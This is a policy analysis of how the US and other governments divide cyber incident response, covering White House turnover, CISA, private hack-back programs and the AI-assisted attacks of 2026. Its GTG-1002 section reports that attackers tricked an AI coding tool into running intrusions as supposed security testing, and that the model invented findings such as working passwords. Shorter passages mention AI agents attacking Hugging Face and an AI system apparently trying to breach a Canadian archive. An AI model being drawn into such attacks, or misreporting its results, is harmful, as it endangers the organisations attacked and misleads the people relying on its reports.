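That director was Sean Cairncross, who took office in August 2025. He had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and had run a foreign aid agency. He had no formal background in cybersecurity, and at his confirmation he promised to rely on people who had one.

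He became a leading figure in the administration's AI policy the following spring, when the AI company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites two sources who said his office led the early calls with industry about the threat, while CISA played a secondary role. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined the calls. The White House thus had more operational contact with companies than Congress seems to have intended in the 2021 law, which requires the director to consult companies in support of CISA and other agencies.

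Cairncross also oversaw the March 2026 cyber strategy and helped draft a June order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for government testing before release. He clashed with other officials and with industry over how much the government should oversee the leading models, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump* reported that some people around him thought his work on the June order exposed gaps in his understanding of cybersecurity.

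### The Super Intelligence Force, without CISA

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, which he calls "super intelligence." Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report should be due around the end of January 2027.

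Trump said the task force would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators and AI companies. CISA already does much of that work with infrastructure operators, but the announcement did not include it, as Geller (2026) noted the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Geller found CISA still missing on November 2. Three weeks later, a White House official listed the bodies Clayton had worked closely with as chair. The list in MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* includes the NSA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director's office, but not CISA. CISA may have taken part without publicity, but by late November there was no public sign that the White House had added it.

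The FBI has a clearer connection to Clayton's group through a Justice Department task force on AI crime, which includes an FBI representative. The attorney general set up the task force on October 13 to serve as the department's main contact with the group (ExecutiveGov, *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*).

CISA has kept working on AI security outside the force. In mid-October, CISA and the NSA led the publication of voluntary guidance urging AI developers to strengthen the sealed test environments that keep models from reaching other networks. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called it the government's most detailed guidance on securing those environments.

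Leaving CISA out of the discussions could still result in companies getting two sets of instructions about the same attack. When the force met on November 12, its members discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. At the time, CISA was waiting for White House approval of its own mandatory reporting rule.

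### The November 2026 changes

The White House announced on Thursday, November 19, that Cairncross was leaving. It was facing criticism over its response to AI tools that could carry out cyberattacks, and over outages caused by patches for flaws AI had found. The next day Trump told reporters, "I didn't think that person was good enough." A person close to Cairncross told Politico that he had resigned. A White House official said that Stephen Miller had begun looking for a replacement in his first week as chief of staff, which suggests that Cairncross would have lost the job whether or not he resigned.

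Hindustan Times cited an unnamed person familiar with the change who said Trump supported firing Cairncross because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. The criticism is reasonable, but it does not explain the timing, since Trump had nominated him with the same credentials. His disputes over AI oversight and the outages probably contributed.

Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former security chief at Unilever, to replace him. The administration first said she would run the office immediately. On November 23 a White House official said she could not run it while awaiting confirmation, probably because federal law generally bars people from serving as acting head of an office they have been nominated to lead. Davies became a senior adviser there instead, and Clayton became acting director.

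Clayton therefore had three jobs. As Director of National Intelligence, he heads the office that PPD-41 puts in charge of intelligence support. As acting National Cyber Director, he is supposed to coordinate that office with the FBI, CISA and other agencies. If the FBI wanted to keep a source secret and CISA wanted to warn companies, he would be coordinating between them while heading another agency involved. One advantage in a fast-moving incident is that he can use his intelligence post to declassify a warning, which the National Cyber Director has no power to do. He helped establish and lead the cybersecurity practice at his former law firm, though most of his career has been in corporate law and financial regulation.

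In *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026), one former CISA official said the change could concentrate more authority in the White House, but another former official said constant turnover had left "no cyber leadership team in place". A senior administration official replied that Clayton intended to stay only until the Senate confirmed Davies, and that his other work overlapped with cybersecurity.

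On November 25, the White House said it would reorganize its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, a parallel body for domestic security. The National Cyber Director's office will become part of the new structure, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, but the announcement gave no completion date.

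It also left unclear what "integrated" will mean for the director. The president can decide whose advice to take, but the office exists by statute, so he cannot abolish it as Bolton's staff abolished the coordinator. If the director works through the councils' staff, the arrangement will resemble the one before 2018. If the councils' cyber staff answer to the director instead, that could end the overlap that began in 2021. Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, is also secretary of state, so he may have little time to settle disputes between the director and the councils' staff.

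### A strong coordinator, or the agencies?

Supporters of a strong coordinator argue that agencies with separate powers and budgets need someone senior to settle their disputes and make them prepare. Supporters also want one official who can speak for the government in a crisis. Those who would leave operations to the agencies reply that the FBI, CISA and the military have the trained people and the legal powers, and that White House approval adds a step. On accountability, DeBacker expects the executive branch to resist congressional inquiries to the director's office more than those to an agency, because the director is a presidential adviser.

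The record since 2017 includes both kinds of arrangement.

| Period | Main White House cyber post | Main incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 to May 2018 | Coordinator | WannaCry, NotPetya |
| May 2018 to January 2021 | Senior director only | Defense of two elections, discovery of SolarWinds |
| January to July 2021 | Deputy national security adviser | Exchange, Colonial |
| July 2021 to January 2025 | Deputy national security adviser and, except for most of 2023, a confirmed director | CrowdStrike, Salt Typhoon |
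| August 2025 to November 2026 | Confirmed director and National Security Council staff | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, first AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 |

The election defense of 2018 and 2020 is the best evidence for leaving operations to the agencies. CISA, the FBI and Cyber Command coordinated well with no senior coordinator above them, though they knew the election dates and had years to prepare. The agencies also formed the SolarWinds group within three days of CISA's emergency directive. The government took about four months to form a group for Salt Typhoon, even with both a director and a deputy national security adviser in office. The cases differ too much to show that the extra officials slowed the response, but they give little support to the idea that a coordinator speeds it up.

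The Colonial Pipeline response shows that the White House can help by choosing a lead department when several have a claim. A White House official with the president's backing had to make that choice, but it didn't have to be the National Cyber Director, since no one had yet taken that office.

The main argument for a strong coordinator is therefore better preparation, and the years without one offer some support for it. GAO found that a strategy lacked timelines just before the SolarWinds breach exposed gaps in agencies' logs. But creating the director did not solve this kind of problem. Most agencies missed their 2023 deadline for better logs, and the national response plan still dates from 2016.

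Supporters can fairly argue that the post has never been properly tested. Confirmed directors served for about 47 of the 70 months between the law's passage and Cairncross's removal, always alongside other White House cyber staff and without power over budgets. Giving the director more say over budgets and plans would test the argument without putting the White House in charge of operations. But this change would take time to show results, and the three confirmed directors left after 19, 13 and 15 months.

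## Technology companies as defenders

In many incidents, a company stopped the harm. Google's filters caught most of the Iranian emails in 2020, CrowdStrike withdrew its own faulty file, and a group of companies kept the Conficker worm's author from using it. Companies mostly acted on their own initiative, but in 2026 the Trump administration began to give them a more official role.

### What companies can do that agencies cannot

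A large technology company sees attacks on its own products as they happen. Microsoft's antivirus program reports suspicious files from Windows computers around the world, and an AI developer can review what customers ask its models to do. No civilian agency has a comparable view of private networks.

The company can also act on what it sees by sending a protective update to every customer or closing an account in any country. It doesn't need a warrant, because customers accept terms of service that allow this, and the constitutional limits on government searches don't apply to a company acting on its own.

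When attackers use servers that a technology company doesn't own, the company can go to civil court. Microsoft has done this since 2010 against botnets, which are networks of infected computers under a criminal's control. It sues the unknown operators, usually under the federal anti-hacking statute (which lets victims sue) and trademark or copyright law. It asks the judge for a temporary order before the operators hear of the case, because they would otherwise move their servers. The order tells hosting companies to disconnect the servers, or registries to hand over web addresses. The operators almost never object in court. However, a hosting company abroad may ignore an American order, so Microsoft also needs foreign partners.

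### Trickbot, October 2020

Trickbot was a botnet that had infected more than a million machines since 2016. Criminals used it to steal passwords and deliver ransomware, and officials feared an attack on election offices before the November 2020 vote. Cyber Command and Microsoft both tried to disrupt it that autumn.

| Date in 2020 | Who acted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 22 and October 1 | Cyber Command | Sends infected computers false settings that cut them off from Trickbot's servers |
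| October 6 | Federal court in Virginia | Grants Microsoft's request for an order |
| October 12 | Microsoft | Announces its operation, with several security and telecommunications companies and a financial industry group |
| October 18 | Microsoft | Counts 120 of 128 known servers disabled |
| October 28 | CISA, FBI and Health and Human Services | Warn hospitals of imminent ransomware attacks by criminals using Trickbot and related software |

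Unnamed officials revealed Cyber Command's role to the Washington Post. They expected to keep the botnet's operators busy for a while, not to destroy the botnet. Microsoft and Cyber Command do not seem to have worked together. The New York Times reported that Microsoft found the government already working against the same target. The overlap probably did no harm, since it gave the criminals two sets of repairs to make, but one operation could as easily have warned them about the other.

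Microsoft initially counted 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators quickly tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. Disabling 94% of the servers did not reduce the crime by the same proportion, because the operators had other software for getting into networks. The warning to hospitals came only ten days after Microsoft's count. Researchers were seeing new Trickbot campaigns by January 2021, and the operators did not retire Trickbot until early 2022.

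The effect therefore lasted weeks, or perhaps three months. That was long enough to cover the election, though nobody has shown that the criminals planned to attack it.

### Ukraine, February 2022

Hours before Russia's invasion on February 24, 2022, Microsoft detected new software designed to wipe computers in Ukraine. By its own account, it alerted the Ukrainian government and, within three hours, updated its antivirus program to block the software. According to the New York Times, Anne Neuberger of the White House asked the company to share details of the code with the Baltic states, Poland and other European countries, in case the software spread as NotPetya had.

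Microsoft detected the software and decided how to respond, and the White House suggested whom else to warn. In 2017, Homeland Security had taken four days to publish its main alert on NotPetya.

Three hours was still too slow for some victims. The security firm ESET, which spotted the software independently, found it on hundreds of Ukrainian machines. Microsoft's update could protect only computers that used its antivirus program and could receive the update. It could not stop another Russian attack that morning, which disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat.

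### GTG-1002, 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002, was using the tool to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, closed the accounts it found, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities. It made the case public on November 13.

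Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important points in each intrusion. The attackers tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, so this was an early example of what an AI attack tool can do, not an autonomous AI incident.

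Several security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical clues, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that would let others check it or search their own networks for signs of the same attack. Some asked why criminals and spies could get so much out of a model that often frustrated honest users. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. It also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

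Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that would hurt its open-source competitors. Anthropic had a commercial interest, since it also promoted Claude for cyber defense.

It seems more plausible that AI could carry out this much of an intrusion after a year in which state hackers adopted tools such as ARTEX. But nobody outside Anthropic can verify the 80% to 90% figure, because Anthropic has the records.

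Closing the accounts cut the attackers off from their tool but did not remove them from any network they had already entered. They could also open new accounts under other names or switch to a model running on their own computers, which no company could turn off.

### The August 2026 memorandum

These companies acted on their own products or with a judge's approval, since they could not legally break into an attacker's computers. On August 12, 2026, Trump signed a White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), that lets vetted American companies take part in operations against the computers of foreign criminal groups, under government control. These operations may secretly collect information from a group's systems, or disrupt or destroy those systems.

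The program belongs to the National Coordination Center, a body set up under a January 2025 immigration order. Two executive directors run it, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. The approval chain works roughly like this:

1. A company learns about a criminal group from its private clients or from a federal, state or local agency.
2. It proposes an operation to the center.
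3. Officials check that the target qualifies and that the plan will not disrupt military, intelligence or police work. If the plan affects an American, the Justice Department reviews it, and the government gets a court order where the law requires one.
4. The two directors consult each other and give the company written approval and instructions.
5. If the operation goes beyond what they approved, for example by reaching a computer in the United States, the company must stop and tell the center at once.

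The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) treats this as a complete ban, but the memorandum's wording limits only the two directors and leaves open whether someone more senior could approve such an operation.

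The memorandum also places few limits on targets. It excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or act wholly under its direction, and officials must assume that neither applies unless they have clear intelligence otherwise. A Russian ransomware gang that sometimes does favors for the security services could therefore qualify as a target. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering groups associated with a state. The narrower exclusion avoids the months of intelligence work that CSIS fears, but it raises the chance of hitting a group that a foreign government wants to protect.

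Lawyers disagree about what to call the program. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) uses "hack back", the popular term for a victim's counterattack. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, rejects that description because a company may act only with the government's written approval. Wiley's reading fits the memorandum better. Mayer Brown points out that companies might not carry out the operations themselves, because one passage refers to operations by the two departments' own personnel. Companies might only build tools and suggest targets.

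The federal anti-hacking statute exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and the memorandum uses similar language to bring companies under that exemption. This may protect them from federal prosecution, but Mondaq's *License To Hack?* notes that it does not protect them from civil suits over damage to bystanders. If the government later prosecuted the criminals, the defense might also demand details of the company's tools and staff. The memorandum cannot change foreign law, so an employee who helped break into a server in another country might be arrested there.

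Companies may also have to put up at least $1 million, which they would lose for "non-compliance" with their contracts. Wiley warns that the term is undefined and that companies should find out what happens if they decline an approved operation. CSIS recommends that Congress give participants broad legal protection for the first year and then review it. CSIS also suggests a smaller trial, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency. That seems wiser than broad protection for operations that nobody has tried.

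The directors had until October 11 to write operating procedures. Four days later, the administration was still moving to appoint the program's leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Lawyers seem to have been still worried about liability later that month, judging by the title of one article, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026). No operation under the program appears to have become public.

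The program has a gap in incident response. A company that discovers an imminent attack on American infrastructure must tell the center, which must tell the Justice Department. The memorandum does not mention CISA, which would normally warn the target. The Homeland Security director could pass the warning on, but it would have been sensible to require this after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

The program would be little help in most autonomous AI incidents. It covers foreign criminal groups, which would not include an AI system that escaped from an American developer's data center.

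### Gold Eagle and the industry alliances

Other partnerships from 2026 concentrate on defense. In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, under an executive order from June. AI models now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several teams may report the same one. Gold Eagle is supposed to remove duplicate reports, confirm which flaws are real, decide which are most dangerous and help get patches to the organizations that need them. Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, and companies join voluntarily. Officials declined to name the participants, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

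Reports go through a system at the CERT Coordination Center, the Carnegie Mellon team the Pentagon funded after the Morris worm. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, said the center has too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. She still thought the project could be valuable if the government ran it well.

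Alex Stamos, the security chief at an AI coding security company, saw no need for the government to step in and would rather it rebuilt CISA. His concern about duplication is reasonable, because IBM, the Linux Foundation and the software security firm Chainguard had all started similar projects. But the government knows more about which flaws foreign hackers want to use, and can help developers decide what to fix first. Treasury is an odd choice to lead, though large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos model.

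Gold Eagle could reduce the number of incidents, but it is not a channel for responding to one. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also by Wiley Rein, advises companies to keep reporting active attacks through existing channels.

Some infrastructure owners have started planning for a crisis without waiting for the federal government. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy were among the companies that launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, connects the alliance to a loss of faith in the government's willingness and ability to help. The alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. Its members can make decisions about their own networks, which no Cyber UCG can do for them. But they can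 afford good security, and a small water utility might have different priorities.

On August 27, more than 100 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter calling for a surge in AI-powered defense. They argued that defenders had a short time to fix old weaknesses before AI attacks became more common and more sophisticated. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, reports that they asked governments to pay for protecting essential services that lack money or staff, and asked AI developers to keep systems that act autonomously traceable. Of these measures, traceability would help responders most in an autonomous AI incident, because they would need to know quickly whose system was responsible. Many of the signers sell the security products and AI models that such a surge would require,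 which is a reason to check their claims about the remedy, even if they are right about the danger.

### How far to rely on companies

Speed and reach are the best arguments for company action. Microsoft protected customers in three hours in 2022, while the FBI took weeks to delete hackers' files from Exchange servers in 2021. A company can also protect customers in dozens of countries without negotiating with each government. Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, defended the August program more broadly, saying that letting businesses help deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

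Accountability is weaker. Nobody outside Anthropic reviewed its decision to close accounts, and a customer who loses access by mistake may have little recourse. Requiring a court order adds outside review, but a judge who hears only one side can miss a problem. In 2014, a court gave Microsoft control of web addresses belonging to No-IP, a small internet company whose service criminals were abusing, and Microsoft accidentally cut off many of No-IP's legitimate customers. Microsoft later agreed that No-IP had not knowingly taken part in the crimes.

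Companies also have their own interests. AT&T and Verizon withheld outside reviews of the Salt Typhoon break-ins from a senator. Under the August memorandum, a bank could pay a company, which could then propose an operation against the criminals who rob that bank. Groups that rob poorer victims could get less attention as a result. The company must disclose such contracts to the center, and this should help if officials choose targets by how much harm the groups do. In an autonomous AI incident, the system's developer might be the responder, the main witness and the party at fault.

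Escalation is mainly a danger when companies act on other people's machines, and a protective update carries much less of this risk. Coker reported warnings that the August program could provoke retaliation or hit the wrong target. CSIS adds that cartels might attack employees. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilizing civilians for national defense 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum. That is too soon to suggest that one caused the other, but each government could cite the other's policy to justify its own.

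Relying on a few companies also gives their executives a say in public decisions. Ukraine's army depended on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and in 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk, rather than any government, made that decision, and he said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. A supplier may also be unable to help at all. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had to contain the July 2026 attack on its network itself.

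## How other countries divide the work

Companies own most of the important networks in other rich democracies too, so those governments also rely on private owners to contain an attack. They differ from the United States, and from each other, in how they organize the government's part. Three questions bring out most of the differences:

- Is there one technical authority, meaning a single agency that helps victims and gives expert advice to everyone else?
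- Is that agency part of an intelligence service?
- Can it order private owners to act?

In the United States, CISA shares the technical role with the NSA and Cyber Command, is not an intelligence agency and generally cannot give companies orders.

| System | One technical authority? | Inside an intelligence agency? | Can it order private owners to act? | Who leads in a major crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
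| Britain | Yes, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Yes, GCHQ | No, though some regulators can | Ministers, in the emergency committee known as COBR |
| France | Yes, ANSSI | No | Partly; in a major crisis the prime minister can order measures at vital companies | The prime minister, with ANSSI leading the technical work |
| Germany | Only at the federal level, the BSI | No | Partly, in regulated sectors | The Interior Ministry federally; states and districts in local disasters |
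| Japan | Not fully; a national office coordinates several bodies | No | Mostly no, though police can act against an attacking server | The prime minister, through the National Cyber Office |
| European Union | No; each member has its own arrangements | Varies by member | Only through members' authorities | The members, with the Council's presidency coordinating the political response |

### Britain

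techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary of the agency's latest report, calls the NCSC the country's technical authority for cyber security. The NCSC opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whose head wrote a foreword to the report, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026). People who intercept foreign hackers' communications can therefore pass what they learn to defenders in the same organization. This should spare the NCSC some of the classification problems that slowed the American response to SolarWinds, but it still has to declassify a warning before most companies can read it.

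Canada, Australia and New Zealand have also put their cyber agencies inside signals intelligence agencies, so CISA is the exception among the five close intelligence allies. The five agencies still work together, and in June 2026 their heads jointly urged organizations to patch faster and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to The National Law Review (2026).

The NCSC leaves criminal investigations to the police and the National Crime Agency. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate more sectors and give the government new powers, but Parliament had not passed it by the end of November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

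In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The 80 amount to one every four or five days. Having a single authority doesn't settle every question of leadership. The NCSC already existed when WannaCry hit British hospitals in 2017, but it was unclear at first who should lead the response.

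Britain is starting a five-year program called Cyber Shield to build automated national defenses against attacks that move too fast for people to coordinate a response by phone. The NCSC will supply the core platform and data, and companies will build the tools. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, has warned that ideas for autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

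### France

France's ANSSI, created in 2009, works under the prime minister's office and handles only cyber defense. The intelligence services and the military carry out offensive hacking, and a coordination group brings them together with ANSSI during an attack.

The main argument for this separation is trust. A company may hesitate to let an intelligence agency into its network. An agency that also hacks may prefer to keep a software flaw secret and exploit it, as the NSA seems to have done before WannaCry. The disadvantage is that intelligence has to pass from one organization to another before defenders can use it.

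ANSSI's best-known case is the attack on the broadcaster TV5Monde. Hackers got into its network in January 2015 and knocked its channels off the air on the evening of April 8. Technicians who were in the building to launch a new channel found a machine the hackers were using and disconnected it. TV5Monde had one channel back early the next morning. ANSSI's experts arrived that day, and rebuilding the network took months.

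The hackers had posed as supporters of Islamic State. France formally blamed Russian military intelligence in April 2025, ten years after the attack. As in most of the American cases, the victim's own staff contained the attack, and the government helped with the investigation and recovery.

### Germany

Germany's federal cyber agency, the BSI, belongs to the Interior Ministry. Federal and state police investigate attacks, separate agencies handle domestic and foreign intelligence, and the army defends its own networks. Since 2011 the federal agencies have shared information through a National Cyber Defense Center. Like a Cyber UCG, the center cannot command its members, but it is permanent.

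Germany's 16 states run their own networks and emergency services, and the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, usually helps them only if they ask. Giving the agency a stronger role in the states would probably require changing the constitution.

On July 6, 2021, ransomware disabled the offices of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district in eastern Germany, including the ones that paid welfare benefits. Three days later the district declared a disaster, the first in Germany over a cyberattack, which made it easier to get outside help. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, sent experts, and the army later sent a small team. The declaration lasted until the end of January 2022, almost seven months after the attack. Faster federal help might have shortened the emergency, but much of that time went to rebuilding a small government's computers with few technical staff.

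### Japan

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defense law, and in July a National Cyber Office replaced a weaker coordinating body. The law, which takes effect in stages through 2027, requires operators of essential infrastructure to report incidents and lets the government analyze some international internet traffic for signs of attack.

The law also lets specially designated police officers order the administrator of an attacking server to stop the attack, or stop it themselves. The military can take similar action against a sophisticated foreign attack if the prime minister orders it. An independent commission normally has to approve each operation first, but officials can inform it afterward if there is no time to get approval.

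This exception could help in an autonomous AI incident, where the attacking system might be running in an identifiable data center. But officials may act on the wrong server, or disrupt an innocent company that shares the server, before anyone outside the operation has checked the plan. The FBI, by contrast, needed a warrant for its Exchange cleanup in 2021.

Japan's old system was still in place when ransomware shut down the computers that managed containers at the Port of Nagoya, the country's largest by cargo volume, at about 6:30 a.m. on July 4, 2023. The port operators' association informed the police and restored the computers with its suppliers, and terminals began reopening on the afternoon of July 6. Ports were not on Japan's list of critical infrastructure at the time, and the government added them in 2024. The new law could have helped warn other ports sooner, but it would not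 have restored Nagoya's computers.

### The European Union

No EU agency takes over a response from the 27 member states. Officials from the members' crisis authorities meet through a network called EU-CyCLONe, and their technical teams share information through a separate network. In June 2025 the members adopted a "cyber blueprint" that describes who should do what in a crisis, but it is a recommendation and gives no one the power to issue orders.

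EU law does require members to give their own authorities some of that power. Under the NIS2 directive, these authorities must be able to issue binding instructions to essential companies on preventing or fixing an incident. Some members were late to put the directive into national law.

The EU's own institutions have a separate response team, CERT-EU. It helped the European Commission respond to an attack in the autumn of 2026, one of several on governments and banks that involved AI.

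### The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026

The table compares one case from each of four places.

| Victim | Detected | Announced | Containment and recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KB Kookmin Bank, South Korea | September 30 | October 2 | The bank shut down the affected server |
| European Commission | October 22 | November 19 | It took several applications offline and had restored most by November 19 |
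| Canada's export permit system | November 25 | November 30 | The foreign ministry shut it down and restored it on November 28 |
| Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | November 26 | November 27 | It took services offline and restored its main benefits platform by December 2 |

**South Korea** divides the work by sector, much as the United States does. The National Intelligence Service checks public bodies, and the science ministry checks private infrastructure. Three financial bodies investigated the bank breaches, according to *Korea's AI blind spot* (The Korea Times, 2026).

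This arrangement still produced quick orders. On October 2, the Financial Services Commission held an emergency meeting and told firms to review their security and share the attackers' internet addresses with other agencies (Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*). Two days later it ordered the firms to block outside access to any system that did not need it. Sharing addresses was a sensible first step because the same attacker's address had turned up at all seven firms then known to be affected (The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*). Another regulator sent the addresses to about 500 firms. American officials got technical evidence from Colonial Pipeline much more slowly.

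Reports of breaches continued after the orders. By October 14, the commission had confirmed incidents at 16 firms, and three more companies reported breaches on October 28, according to The Korea Times' *Wave of cyber breaches exposes growing risks to Korea's digital economy* (2026). Some of these break-ins may have happened before the orders.

Slow detection was a bigger weakness. Shinhan Bank took more than 15 hours to notice its breach, Hana Bank almost 42 and KB Kookmin almost 68, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that in some incidents Canadian officials handled, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in its cloud systems in under three hours. A better-organized government could not have helped the banks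 in those first hours, because they did not yet know they had anything to report.

On November 3, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung ordered a review of plans for a single cybersecurity body covering both the public and private sectors. Experts quoted in *Korea mulls creation of cross-gov't cybersecurity command* (Bahk, 2026) said the body would need real authority. Lim Jong-in, who heads a university's AI committee, had already proposed a task force led by the presidential office in an interview for *Fines won't fix problem* (Lee, 2026). The country's privacy regulator, meanwhile, started its own emergency response system, according to *Korea launches emergency response as AI-powered hacking surges* (Korea JoongAng Daily).

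**The European Commission** took four days to confirm the attack and announced it 24 days later, after Politico had reported it. The attack disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). A spokesperson said that publicizing defensive measures could make them less effective.

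That may justify withholding details, but it doesn't explain four weeks of public silence about the attack. On November 5, CERT-EU did warn others about ARTEX, the AI attack tool it had reportedly found in the case (Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026)). Officials can therefore warn other possible victims without naming the first. There is no public sign that the EU's crisis network took part.

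**Canada** has one technical authority, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, but several officials spoke about the attacks. The government's chief information officer disclosed weeks of suspicious activity on government networks, and the foreign minister announced the breach of the permit system (WXXI News, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, 2026). The next day the prime minister said the attackers had compromised "some data", while the defense minister said he could not tell whether this included personal data (CityNews, *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase*, 2026). That evening the foreign minister's office said the breach affected 4,600 people or organizations and 125,000 documents.

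An earlier Canadian case was closer to an autonomous AI incident. In early October, the research firm Transluce warned the government that an AI system had apparently tried to break into Library and Archives Canada, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*.

**Britain's** Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and welfare benefits, announced its disruption within a day and called it a deliberate attack on the second day (The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026). It kept making payments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham credited a "well-rehearsed plan" for taking services offline, and the department brought in 600 extra helpline staff (LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*).

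Recovery was slower. The department restored services in stages with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, and said that hurrying could create "a much bigger risk" for customers (Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*). New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, still had to prove their identity by phone or in person when its platform came back (LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*).

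Burnham told Parliament that the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. On the same day, his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested it was AI-enabled. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that neither statement made clear whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

### Should the United States have one cyber agency?

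Supporters of a central agency say it gives victims one number to call and the public consistent information. A single number is useful, especially for a small company or town that may not know which agency it needs. The benefit to the public is less evident in the 2026 cases. Britain and Canada each have a single technical authority but still gave the public differing or piecemeal accounts.

The differences in speed do not show which structure works best. Britain had to announce the attack quickly because millions of people use the services that went offline, while the Commission could more easily keep quiet about an attack on its staff systems. Canada restored one permit system, a much smaller job than restoring a national benefits service. Governments also choose which incidents and response times to publish, so a slow response may never become known.

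Even a clear British success might not transfer to the United States, which has about five times as many people and more companies and military systems for foreign states to attack. Britain's Parliament can reorganize its agencies by passing an ordinary law, but the 50 American states would keep control of much of their own response whatever Congress did. A central agency also can't guarantee good security. In January 2026, almost ten years after the NCSC opened, the British government admitted that its approach to securing its own departments had failed.

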